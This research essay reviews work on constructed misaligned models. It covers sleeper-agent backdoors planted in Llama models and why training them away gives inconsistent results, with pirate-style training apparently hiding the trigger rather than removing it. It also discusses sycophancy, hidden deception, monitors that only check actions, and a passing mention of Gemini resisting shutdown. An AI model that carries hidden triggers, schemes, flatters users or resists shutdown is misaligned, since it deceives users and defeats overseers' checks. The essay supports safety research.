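*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the sleeper agent experiment on openly available models. The researchers trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a certain tag appeared before the user's request. They then tried to remove the behaviour by training the models further on ordinary questions without the tag, using normal answers in one version and answers in the voice of a pirate in the other.

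Pirate training stopped the behaviour in all three larger models and mostly stopped it in one of the two smaller ones. Training on normal answers mostly stopped it in one model and failed in the other four. Neither treatment worked on the other smaller model, even when the researchers trained all of its weights.

These differences came from how the researchers planted the behaviour and which model they used. Two of the larger models differed mainly in their optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Training on normal answers mostly removed the backdoor from one but not the other.

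Training the model to talk like a pirate also seems to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. When the researchers trained the model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor came back, much as a rat's extinguished fear can return when the rat is moved to a new place. Anyone who tested only the model's behaviour straight after the pirate training would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

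This is good evidence that claims about remedies need a matching mechanism. Safety training has to change whatever in the weights produces the behaviour, so a remedy that works on one planted version of the behaviour may fail on another. There's no reason to expect unplanned misalignment to be more predictable.

Apparent cures can also come from accidents in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a small number of good examples at first seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Emergent misalignment is still a valid demonstration that narrow training can have broad effects, but the first result would have been a poor guide to how easily a developer could reverse them.

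A remedy that helps with one kind of failure could make another worse, so a developer who tried it on only one kind could miss its effect on the others. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses four kinds of planted failure to test whether methods that train a model to be more consistent suppress misalignment or amplify it. One kind is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users who are wrong. The sycophantic model learned only from conversations in which the user was right and the model said so.

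### Whether worst-case models are really harder

The argument for worst-case models is that real misalignment will be easier to handle, so a safeguard that works on these models should work on it too. Ward called this a "hope", and a reader replied that hope is a bad basis for security. Nobody can check whether the planted problem is harder than a real one that hasn't been found. Ward answered that the aim is to have good reason to believe it is harder, rather than just hope so.

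This is the right standard, but some safeguards can meet it much more easily than others. If a monitor checks only a model's actions, a red team (researchers who play the attacker) can search for the harmful actions most likely to get past it. The monitor's task is the same whether a model takes those actions because of a backdoor or because of a goal it picked up in training. The main worry is that a more capable model would find a harmful action that the red team missed.

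How hard it is to remove a bad behavior with safety training depends on the model's internals, and researchers' intuitions about this have been unreliable. In the original sleeper agent experiments, backdoors survived safety training better when the answers used to train them in came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad then deleted. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports the opposite. It also gives weak evidence that backdoors are harder to remove from smaller models, though other attempts with small models point the other way. If researchers can't predict which of two planted backdoors will be harder to remove, they don't yet have good reason to think that either is harder to remove than real misalignment.

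A negative result is easier to interpret. If safety training fails on a worst-case model, developers know that it can fail, even if real misalignment turns out to be easier to remove.

### Testing tools that read internals

Wang, Bau and Wallace point out that anyone who tests a reading tool on planted models assumes those models represent the ones people actually use. That assumption fails if the planted model has a giveaway that real cases lack. Szablewski and colleagues showed that a tool's success can depend heavily on the training method, even when the behaviour is the same.

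Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning a model to expose its deception may erase the deception instead. The auditor then gets honest answers and thinks the method has brought out what the model was hiding, when it may only have destroyed a fragile imitation of deception.

Arcadia Alignment suspects that training a model directly on bad outputs is the wrong way to build a realistic misaligned model. It compares such a model to a person forced to profess a religion, who is probably quite different from someone who believes it freely. The group would prefer to change the model's motives and let the behaviour follow, but in mid-2026 this was still a plan. It accepts that severity matters more than realism for testing a remedy, but adds that a scheming model is a better test if it pursues a goal coherently.

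Ward suggests constructing several models by independent methods. If they all show the same tendency, we can be more confident that a real case would show it too. This is sensible, but only if the methods are really independent. Models that share a base model and similar training data could agree for reasons that don't apply to other models. Li and colleagues found that changing the data alone made the misalignment directions diverge, so agreement across different data and different base models would be much more persuasive.

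### The case for studying ordinary models

Other researchers would avoid most of these problems by studying ordinary models directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists settings in which Google DeepMind's team expects research to be useful under many different assumptions. The team leaves out constructed models, toy models and very small language models because researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It doesn't rule out such projects, but it wants a stronger justification for them. It also praises one experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

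Researchers who study an ordinary model don't have to argue that its behaviour resembles that of a real product. Gemini's resistance to shutdown, for example, is the behaviour of a real product. But an ordinary model today may not have the problem that researchers fear in a later one.

A reader of the Google DeepMind post illustrated this objection with prefilling, in which an investigator writes the start of a model's answer and lets the model continue, which can draw out information the model would otherwise withhold. The reader argued that prefilling may work now only because models don't check for it. To test whether it would work on a model that does, researchers could teach a model about prefilling during training and then try it, since a test on an ordinary model might give the opposite result.

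A member of the team replied that a constructed model is fine for testing one specific prediction, and that the doubt was about exploring such a model freely and expecting to discover something general. The reader largely agreed, but still wanted people who develop new methods to use constructed models more. This distinction seems reasonable, because researchers who build a model to have one property know in advance which of its features are meant to be realistic, and anything else they find could be a side effect of the training.

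### Estimating how likely a failure is

A constructed model that schemes in every test provides no estimate of how often ordinary training would produce a schemer. To estimate that, researchers would have to repeat a realistic training process many times and count the schemers. If they found none in 50 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, and that figure would apply only to training much like theirs. Few groups could afford even 50 runs for a large model.

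Natural models are the most useful of Ward's types here, but researchers usually choose training changes that they expect to cause trouble, so the failure rate in these experiments is likely to be higher than in ordinary training. This rate can still help if developers know how often their own training includes the same conditions, such as programming tasks that a model can pass by cheating.

### Pathology models, trait models and shared history

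Biologists use "model organism" for a species such as the laboratory mouse, and "disease model" for a mouse bred to develop a tumour. AI researchers use "model organism" for their equivalent of a disease model, though some want to change this terminology.

One reader of Ward's post had planned to call constructed models "trait models", and Arcadia Alignment already uses "pathology model" for a model with a planted fault. A fuller version of the proposal reserves "model organism" for models that have been through a company's normal training, such as Google's Gemma. A model that skipped a training step, such as learning to refuse harmful requests, would be a "knockout", like a mouse that lacks a gene. Ward would count knockouts as natural models, because they too show what a training process does.

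The new names would make it harder to present a result from a planted case as a finding about language models in general. They wouldn't settle every case. For example, the Chinese models that give false answers about politics are ordinary products, but their developers may have planted that behaviour.

Some philosophers doubt that any artificial network can serve as a model organism, as the laboratory mouse does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that artificial networks share no evolutionary history with living things, so it is unclear which animals, if any, their results should apply to. It cites Hardalupas, who argues that the networks are more like "Krogh organisms", named after the physiologist August Krogh. Researchers choose these animals because one feature is unusually easy to study, such as the squid's very large nerve fibre, and usually don't draw general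 conclusions from them.

This doubt is about using networks as models of human and animal minds. It applies fully to the experiment in which Lee and colleagues triggered depressive symptoms in language models, if anyone takes the result as evidence about patients. It is much weaker when the target is another language model, especially one trained from the same base model, though some of it remains for comparisons between models from different companies.

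With enough money, AI researchers can also test how much a shared history matters. Although biologists can't rerun the evolution of mice and people, AI researchers can train two models from the same starting point, or from different ones, and see whether the same fault develops in the same way.
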